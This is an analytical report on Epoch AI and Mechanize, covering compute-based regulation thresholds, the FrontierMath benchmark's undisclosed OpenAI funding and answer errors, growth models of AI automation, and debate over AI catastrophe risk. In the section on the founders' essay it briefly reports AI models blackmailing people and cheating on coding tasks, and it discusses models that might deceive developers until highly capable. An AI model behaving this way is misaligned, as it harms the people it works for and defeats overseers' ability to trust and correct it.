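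Epoch AI concluded that governments would need either more staff to supervise the growing number of models or a threshold that changes over time. Epoch AI's definition of frontier models changes in this way because it goes by rank. If a law used such a definition, a developer would find it hard to know its duties in advance, because they would depend on what its rivals trained. The EU faces a version of this choice. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure, but that four months before the rules were due to become enforceable, it had not committed to doing so.

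### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Some critics object to such forecasts and thresholds because training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and an even poorer guide to whether it is dangerous. There is good evidence for the first claim. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tests, probably with less training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how language models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, without extra training. It concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific abilities will appear.

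A model's danger also depends on things that compute doesn't measure, such as what it learned and who can use it. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes the video generators Sora and Veo. They could help someone produce convincing fakes, but the threshold puts them in the same category as models that can write software to attack a computer network.

In reply, Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities because it is linked to benchmark scores. To test how close this link is, its staff hid the known compute figure for each model in turn and estimated it from the model's scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small when models differ by factors of hundreds. But the method overestimated the compute of DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, by a factor of 4.6. The staff also left out older, less efficient models when fitting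 the curves, and did not apply the method to reasoning models. The test therefore shows a close link among models built in similar ways at about the same time, but not that 10²⁵ FLOP will indicate the same capabilities in 2028 as it did in 2023.

Compute is useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Starting with the largest models also requires far fewer staff than testing every model. These are good reasons to use compute to choose which models to examine, especially in the EU, where a developer can contest the presumption. They don't support forecasts that a certain amount of compute will produce an automated researcher or help someone build a weapon.

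### Official reports and actual decisions

Official assessments draw on Epoch much as the forecasts do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses Epoch's charts of training compute and AI companies' revenue. The report's range of 2x to 6x for algorithmic progress is close to the interval Ho and colleagues published in 2024, but much narrower than the 1.5x to 64x of Epoch AI's later recalculation.

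One document can draw very different conclusions from the same growth rate. The summary of the chapter on future capabilities states that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, while the main text calculates that it would grow about 3,000-fold if the current trend continued. At 5x a year, the first figure represents three years of growth and the second five. The document also warns that progress at the top of the 2x to 6x range could cut the compute needed for a given ability by 10 to 100 times by 2030. But four years at 6x a year would cut it by about 1,300 times, and a cut of 10 to 100 times implies a yearly rate of only 1.8x to 3.2x. A regulator who relied on the 10 to 100 times figure would underestimate how quickly small developers could match today's largest models.

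The writers advise regulators to make rules that can adapt to or withstand rapid changes in AI progress. This advice does not depend on either calculation and is sensible anywhere in the range.

Other institutions use Epoch mainly as a source of data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch's database as the basis for its section on notable models, and warns that the database is neither a census of all models nor a full map of AI development. Epoch AI says the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency have cited its work. It also advised the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, and briefed members of the US Congress. A British official supported Epoch's projection of model counts and gave input throughout the project.

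It is harder to find a decision that would have been different without Epoch. The forecasts are the clearest case, because changing Epoch's chip trend in Dean's calculation would change the answer. The evidence from grantmaking is suggestive. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance and policy grants at Coefficient Giving, told Epoch AI that the timing of advanced AI was a key question for the grantmaker's AI strategy, and that the grantmaker's new analysis of it often used numbers from Epoch's reports. He did not name a grant that had changed as a result. In regulation, Epoch's counts have strengthened the case for updating the EU threshold, but the Commission had not updated it by April 2026.

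Muehlhauser's and Lifland's comments come from a survey of people who use Epoch's work, and Epoch chose which answers to publish in a document that also asked for donations. The comments are reliable evidence that these people use the figures, but weaker evidence of how much the figures matter overall. Another respondent, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, called Epoch "highly trusted by all camps" in Washington because people did not suspect it of motivated reasoning. Few of the officials who cite Epoch's estimates could check them, so its influence depends heavily on that trust.

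## FrontierMath and OpenAI's undisclosed funding

Epoch's reputation for independence suffered its first serious damage in January 2025, three months before Mechanize launched. Epoch admitted that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

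### How the benchmark works

By 2024 the best models scored over 90% on older mathematics tests such as GSM8K and MATH, so these tests could no longer distinguish between strong models. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a much harder test on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create its hundreds of original problems, in fields from number theory to algebraic geometry. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Epoch tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

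Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. The answers are so large or complicated that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. Other mathematicians review each problem for errors, ambiguity, difficulty and possible shortcuts. The model can reason at length and run Python code. It submits its answer as a short program, and Epoch's software runs it and compares the output with the known solution. A correct answer earns one point, and there is no partial credit.

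This makes grading easy and objective, but because only the final answer counts, a model can earn the point without a proof or by a method the problem's author did not intend. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, one version of that model apparently solved a problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

The problems had to be new and unpublished, because a model trained on a problem and its solution may simply reproduce the answer. Epoch therefore had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. Many people concluded that AI companies had no access to the problems.

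### What OpenAI had paid for

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model and said it had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch published a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper, adding a sentence that thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI. The new sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions.

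An Epoch contractor with the username "Meemi" complained about the undisclosed funding on the forum LessWrong in January, and *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) brought the complaint to a wider audience. Meemi wrote that Epoch had not told contributors about OpenAI's role even after the public announcement. Meemi argued that contributors should have been able to decide whether to do work that might help a company build more capable models.

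Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum that Epoch had made a mistake and should have refused any deal that prevented it from being open with contributors. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the main terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share problems or answers with anyone else.

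Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, under a contract it had chosen to sign. It asked before the November release but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, which is why it did not name OpenAI in November. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many heard nothing at all. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some of them about funding from an AI lab, without naming it, but not systematically.

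Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the material, but only verbally. Forum readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. As Besiroglu described it, the promise covered only training, so OpenAI could still use the problems to compare experimental models. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. His statement went further than the verbal agreement, but it was equally hard to check and covered only those two models.

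The 50 withheld solutions, known as the holdout set, were meant as an outside check. If a model did much better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others, Epoch would have reason to suspect the model had learned the answers in training. The set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that he personally believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

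Epoch AI divides FrontierMath's problems into tiers by difficulty, from advanced undergraduate work in Tier 1 to research in Tier 4, which it added in 2025. When Epoch later tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the first three tiers. The model solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 OpenAI couldn't. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 problems held back in the lower tiers, the gap there would have to reach about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The results are therefore evidence against wholesale memorisation, but they don't rule out a smaller advantage for OpenAI.

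### Why o3 scored 10% in Epoch's own test

On 18 April 2025, soon after OpenAI released o3, Epoch published an independent FrontierMath result of about 10% for the model. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, treated the difference from the 25% claimed in December as a reason to examine benchmark claims more closely. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*, OpenAI attributed the difference to having tuned the released model for speed.

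Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three more possible causes. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It may have let the model use more compute while answering. It also tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 is 29. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, the released model would have scored 16% on those 180. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the model, its tools or its compute. OpenAI had said in December that its figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* relays Glazer's statement that the model had reasoned for drastically longer than users' versions could.

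The gap is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cheated, because a model that had memorised the answers would not have needed to reason for long. But most people who heard the 25% figure in December could not have known that the model they would eventually use would score much lower.

### Faulty problems and a saturated test

Errors in the problems turned out to be the most serious flaw in FrontierMath's scores. At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later listed known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious assumption for the error rate.

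Both figures were far too low. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

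Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, it removed seven of the 50 problems and corrected another 12.

Such errors can lower scores because a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. In one public sample problem, several models answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as written. Epoch had made a mistake in the wording, so the answer key had a different number.

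The table shows high scores on Tier 4 over time. The Decoder reported Epoch's results for January and June 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The last result is OpenAI's own, from *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date | Model | Version of the test | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
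| July 2025 | Best model at launch | Original | About 5% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 98% |

Part of the jump from 38% to 88% comes from the corrections, so it exaggerates how much the models improved in those months. The 88% and 98% scores are both on the corrected version, so the corrections did not contribute to the rise between them.

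By 12 September 2026 Epoch had declared Tier 4 saturated, because AI models had solved every problem in it at least once. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one, which the mathematician Jay Pantone wrote. 量子位 reports that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts to his problems, whereas Astra's solution resembled his own. Saturation took 14 months, although Epoch had once written that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

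### A hidden sponsor and a useful tool

Critics of FrontierMath objected to both the secrecy about its funding and OpenAI's access to the benchmark. Epoch had a conflict of interest because OpenAI was paying for a benchmark that would test its own models. Epoch didn't disclose this when it presented FrontierMath as an independent measure, so contributors couldn't consider it when they decided whether to take part, and readers couldn't consider it when OpenAI announced a record. Disclosing the funding would have solved most of this problem.

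A developer that has FrontierMath's problems and answers can use them to decide what to build, even if it never trains a model on them. It can test every experimental model on the problems, keep the changes that raise the score and drop the rest. If Epoch kept the problems and tested only finished models, the developer would get one score at the end and learn much less. Some forum readers who feared faster AI progress cared more about this use than about training. The same worry arose later over whether Mechanize might reuse Epoch's benchmarks.

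The holdout set cannot show whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose better methods. Those methods would also improve its models' performance on the withheld problems, so scores on the two sets would still match.

Epoch defended the partnership on practical grounds. A benchmark of this size was expensive, and Epoch had approached several potential funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Epoch also argued that industry sponsors make a benchmark more influential and that clients normally own the work they commission. Besiroglu added that developers benefit from tests their models have not seen, which gives them a reason not to train on the problems. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about cheating, but it does not address the concern about access, because a test that models have not trained on is also a better guide for a developer choosing between experimental models.

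It is unclear how much OpenAI gained. It could have hired mathematicians itself, although some might have refused or asked for more money than they would from a nonprofit. Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the corrected test in June 2026, even though Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access to the problems. A developer evidently did not need that access to reach a high score, but it may still have helped OpenAI reach one sooner.

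Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. Its later reports are much more specific. The GPT-5.4 report, for example, states exactly how many problems and solutions OpenAI could see and gives separate scores for the withheld ones. When Epoch tested Grok 4, it disclosed that xAI had paid for the test and provided compute, and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement.

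OpenAI could read the problems in the original holdout set but not the solutions, so it could in principle have paid someone to solve them. For Tier 4, Epoch withheld 20 of the 48 private problems along with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of those 20. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected benchmark.

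In September 2026 Epoch launched a test that does not rely on secrecy. The test, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The problems and the test software are public, so no sponsor can have privileged access, and there is no answer key that could contain errors. Solutions will eventually enter training data, so Epoch plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training ended. In the official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none.

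## The founders' case for automating labour quickly

Besiroglu and Erdil have argued since 2023 that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The founders' case for Mechanize starts with this claim. They add that most of the gain will come from automating ordinary jobs, that delay harms people alive today, and that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is too weak to justify waiting.

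### How AI workers could speed up growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when inflation-adjusted world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. Growth has recently averaged about 3% a year. The paper, which Open Philanthropy supported, weighs three arguments for explosive growth and nine against.

All three arguments start from the observation that a company can use its profits to build more machines but not more workers. If AI can replace workers, companies can buy more labour the way they buy machines, and a richer economy can afford more of it.

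In the first argument, better technology adds to this effect. Output is

Y = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is all equipment, including the computers that do people's jobs. Research improves technology, but ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here I is investment in research, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if

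λ/φ + β > 1

One estimate of λ/φ for the US economy is about 0.32, so the condition holds only if β is above 0.68. If duplicating every factory and computer would double output, β is 1 and the condition holds easily.

The second argument assumes no technological progress at all. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker must be for the economy to grow more than 30% a year when society invests a share s of its output:

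cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate the cost by assuming that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. Hardware in 2023 supplied about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar, so a worker would cost $15,000. Society would then need to invest 20% of its output, similar to past savings rates in Western countries.

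If the brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, another serious estimate, a worker would cost $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produced. But the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. After ten years that worker would cost about $9,400, and a savings rate of 14% would be enough. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of rising demand on chip prices.

The third argument allows people to keep some jobs. Suppose AI makes most tasks almost free but people must still do a fraction f of them. Output then rises by a factor of

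f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds up the others. With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. If that takes ten years, the economy grows 58% a year, but if it takes twenty, growth is only 26%. The formula also assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computers in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, and they consider this the least robust of their arguments.

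They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Regulation is one of the obstacles they take most seriously, and they accept that strict rules might be prudent. But they think rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have to cooperate for decades while AI became cheaper to train. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

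The reasoning is sound as a conditional claim, since standard economic models do predict much faster growth if AI can replace nearly all workers at a reasonable cost. The models don't predict when AI will be able to do this, and the founders disagree about the timing. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected it in 10 to 15. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the change in 2045 or later, with the economy then doubling every year or two, according to the description of another podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

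### Epoch's GATE model

In March 2025, a month before Mechanize's launch, Epoch released *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), a more detailed model of the same process. Its three parts form a loop: investment buys compute, compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

The first part tracks the world's stock of effective compute, with S standing for software efficiency. Software improves through research, following the same kind of equation as technology in the 2023 paper:

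growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where θ is a constant. A similar equation covers chips. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, whereas a better chip design helps only when someone buys new chips.

The second part converts compute into a share of tasks that AI can do. Below some threshold of training compute, that share stays at its starting value f₀. Above it, the share rises steadily with each tenfold increase in effective compute:

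f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × n/Δ

Here Δ is the number of tenfold increases between the threshold and full automation, and n is the number that developers have achieved so far. If AI starts with 10% of tasks and developers have completed three of five tenfold increases, it can do 0.1 + 0.9 × 3/5, or 64%, of tasks. Compute used to run a model also counts. In one example from the paper, a 100-fold increase in this compute is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

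The third part calculates output:

Y = A × W^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

W is the combined work of people and AI, K is capital, and F is anything that investment can't increase, such as land. The exponents set the importance of each. GATE holds general technology, A, constant. It combines tasks so that a shortage of labour in one reduces the value of the others, as in the 2023 paper. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to give people the most benefit over time.

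*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. A second scenario assumes that developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and that displaced workers can't change occupation. The economy still grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation.

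Other results are hard to believe. In the default scenario, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely, and the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were also incredulous. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho treat the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

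The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, called it an impressive achievement and praised its realistic treatment of technological progress. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that the model ignores regulation, social resistance and the possibility that people lose control of AI. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), advises against reading the results as precise predictions. It also explains that the model assumes enough compute will eventually automate every task, and that software alone can replace workers even where robots would be needed in practice. GATE is therefore useful for working out the consequences of those assumptions but provides no evidence for them.

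### Ordinary jobs before research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in March 2025, Erdil and Barnett disputed the view of several heads of AI companies that science will be the main benefit of AI. They estimated that spending on research and development accounted for about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1988 and 2022, or about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

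American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research, while the country invests $5 trillion in capital and spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that a developer who wants to create the most economic value should automate the work the economy spends the most on.

They also expect research to be hard to automate. A US occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples, operating equipment and directing studies. An AI that could do all of this could already do most other jobs. They therefore expect several waves of automation to disrupt the labour market and change public opinion before AI transforms science.

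*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons AI research might be automated early. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first AI workers cost a lot to run. Mistakes also matter less in research, since one very good idea can make up for many bad ones. Few regulations require a human to do the work, and AI companies know it well and have plenty of data about it. According to the reply, a government may also care more about research on chips and weapons than about total output.

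These points weaken the claim about the order of automation more than the claim about value. Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who do most of their work on a computer. But even if AI research is automated early, it is a tiny part of the economy, so its importance depends on whether faster research would speed up further research.

### The cost of delay

In a forum comment defending Mechanize, Barnett wrote that faster AI development would bring medical, technological and economic benefits sooner to people alive today. He did not think it would predictably cause long-term harms large enough to outweigh those benefits.

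A rough calculation shows what this argument requires. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, so that a one-year delay costs 30 million lives. If people used the extra year to make AI safer, and this reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by x, the delay would save 8 billion × x lives on average. The two sides are equal when

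x = 30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4%

So a delay that reduced the risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile even to someone who cares only about people now alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept the same delay for a much smaller reduction. Barnett's conclusion can still be right if the risk is very low or if waiting does little to reduce it, but he can't show either by pointing to the benefits of AI.

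### Whether AI could set off its own rapid improvement

The founders are confident about risk partly because they doubt the prospect of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised runaway process in which AI improves AI software without needing much more hardware. Such a sudden jump would leave little time to notice and fix problems.

GATE's equation for software efficiency shows when a runaway could occur. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to S:

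growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−φ)

If λ is greater than φ, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year and λ were 0.8.

| Doubling | φ = 0.5 (λ/φ = 1.6) | φ = 1.1 (λ/φ = 0.73) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
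| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 78 months |

Earlier work at Epoch had suggested that if researchers' effort were the only input, an explosion was about as likely as not. In the Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett argue that it isn't the only input, because researchers also need compute to run experiments, and more AI researchers can't fully replace it. Among the areas of software they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at about 3x to 4x a year. They think this suggests that experiments matter, though it doesn't show how much.

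The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett argue that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold.

A simple formula shows why. If research effort R and experimental compute E are equally important, total research input is

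(½ × R^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table holds compute fixed and shows how much total input rises as research effort grows.

| Increase in research effort | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4x | 2.9x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 3.7x | 7.5x | 10x |
| 1,000,000x | 5.0x | 88x | 1,000x |
| Unlimited | 5.0x | 512x | No limit |

With σ at 0.7, no number of AI researchers can raise total input much more than fivefold, so progress must eventually slow as ideas get harder to find. With σ at 0.9, the limit is a hundred times higher. With σ at 1, there is no limit, but total input grows only with the square root of research effort, so progress accelerates only if φ is below 0.4, instead of below 0.8.

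Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research. Their argument gives a good reason to doubt that AI researchers alone could cause an explosion, but a figure from manufacturing can't show that such an explosion is unlikely.

More recent evidence on this point is mixed. The University of Chicago team found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute, which supports Erdil and Barnett. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves the question open, because researchers might turn to less compute-hungry methods if compute stopped growing.

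Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describe a way round the shortage of compute. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* recounts their argument that AI could also automate research on chip technology. Better chips would allow more experiments, and faster software progress would help design better chips. This loop would be slower than one in software alone, because manufacturers would have to produce the new chips before anyone could use them. In a third version, AI would also expand the factories and the rest of the supply chain, which is close to the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett expect.

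Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that programming tools had already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. A critic commenting on the same reply answered that AI had only recently become good at coding and that most organisations had not yet adapted to it. That objection is fair, and Erdil and Barnett's observation is now a year and a half old. GATE can't settle the matter either. Potlogea and Ho explain that software efficiency in the model could rise explosively only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year, so the model effectively rules out a software explosion by design.

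### Why the founders discount catastrophe

In November 2025 the founders responded to people who said their work would destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) answers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will produce AI with alien preferences, and that once it is powerful enough it will kill everyone while pursuing those preferences.

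The founders mainly complain that the book offers almost no evidence for this. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases in which AI models blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do these things too, so the cases aren't evidence of alien motives. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as possible pretence. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

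They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. Training directly adjusts every parameter in a neural network. The founders compare this to the way a child learns the values of the surrounding culture. They therefore expect developers to get something close to what they train for.

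Finally, they doubt that developers will have only one chance to make powerful AI safe. They expect AI to pass through a stage where, like Microsoft, it is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. During that stage, developers could find and correct faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

One commenter on the forum copy of the essay replied that some arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because a model may be unable to deceive its developers until it is very capable, so the absence of deception in weaker models shows little about stronger ones. Another argued that AI does not need alien goals to be dangerous, since a person with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfish motives would also be a threat.

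The second reply especially weakens the founders' treatment of the blackmail and cheating cases, because behaviour that resembles human behaviour can still be unsafe in a system much more powerful than any human. Their argument about gradual correction is stronger, but it assumes that faults will be visible early and that developers will have time to fix them, and faster development reduces that time.

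The essay is effective against the claim, made in Yudkowsky and Soares's prominent book, that catastrophe is nearly certain. But most of the case for caution requires only a modest probability of catastrophe. In the calculation above, a delay was worthwhile if it reduced the risk by half a percentage point, and doubts about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory don't show that the risk is lower than half a percent.

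### A fixed path and what one company can add

Mechanize has also argued that nobody can do much to change where AI is heading. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) holds that physical constraints and economic pressures have already determined the course of civilisation, and that humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than a captain steering a ship. On this view, refusing to work on full automation achieves little because it is coming anyway.

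*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who largely shares this view of technology, agrees that the way a society produces things shapes the society. But it finds almost no support for the essay's claim that a highly automated world will be a very good one. The essay argues for the first claim at length and gives the second a paragraph and a half. Even a convincing case that automation is inevitable would not show that people should welcome it or speed it up.

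If both full automation and its date were already settled, Mechanize could not bring any benefits forward. The founders' case therefore needs the weaker claim that automation will happen eventually but people can affect when. In that case, regulators and other companies can affect the date too. A company that brings full automation forward by a month can claim a month of extra benefits, but it also gives governments and researchers a month less to prepare.

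Timing could also change the outcome, because workers might have more or less bargaining power at different dates, and safety researchers might have better or worse methods. Someone who accepts that automation is inevitable can therefore still think that how fast it arrives and who controls it matter a great deal.

### Starting with software engineers

Mechanize's first target was software engineering. Chris Leong, a regular writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought this even harder to defend than the company's original plan to automate work in general. Programming is among the occupations closest to AI research, so progress in automating it could speed up AI development much more directly than broad automation of shops or accounting offices would.

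Barnett answered that he thought a software explosion was unlikely. Without one, he saw nothing special about programming beyond its large and growing share of the wages paid to office workers. On this view, the choice of programming follows from the broad-automation argument, under which it makes sense to start where the economy spends a lot on labour. He added that even if an explosion were likely, he would not expect the work to do more harm than good, because he thought faster AI progress was good for the world.

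Leong asked whether Barnett was sure enough to "bet the house on it". Leong wrote that AI was already advancing very quickly, and that if the founders feared stagnation, they could have waited until progress stalled.

Barnett's answer is consistent, but it depends on the least certain part of the founders' economics. Automating programmers first is an ordinary business decision if the need for experiments and compute slows AI research as much as Erdil and Barnett suppose, but otherwise it speeds up the process most likely to produce a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Erdil and Barnett had themselves advised AI companies to focus on ordinary office tasks, such as browsing the internet and using commercial software, and had grouped coding with the abstract reasoning they thought others overrated.

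## What Mechanize builds and what became of the company

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025 with the aim of fully automating work. They planned to make virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Within six weeks they had decided to start with software engineering. By August 2026 Besiroglu was working for Google.

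### The launch and the wage figures

Technology investors funded Mechanize. The company lists Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; Sholto Douglas; and Marcus Abramovitch. None of Epoch's large donors is on the list.

At launch, the founders measured their market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Total wages are a poor guide to what a seller of automation could earn, because an employer will switch to AI only if it costs less than the worker, and competition between AI developers should push the price down further. Most of the saving would then go to employers and their customers. Much paid work is also physical, whereas Mechanize's product trains models to use computers.

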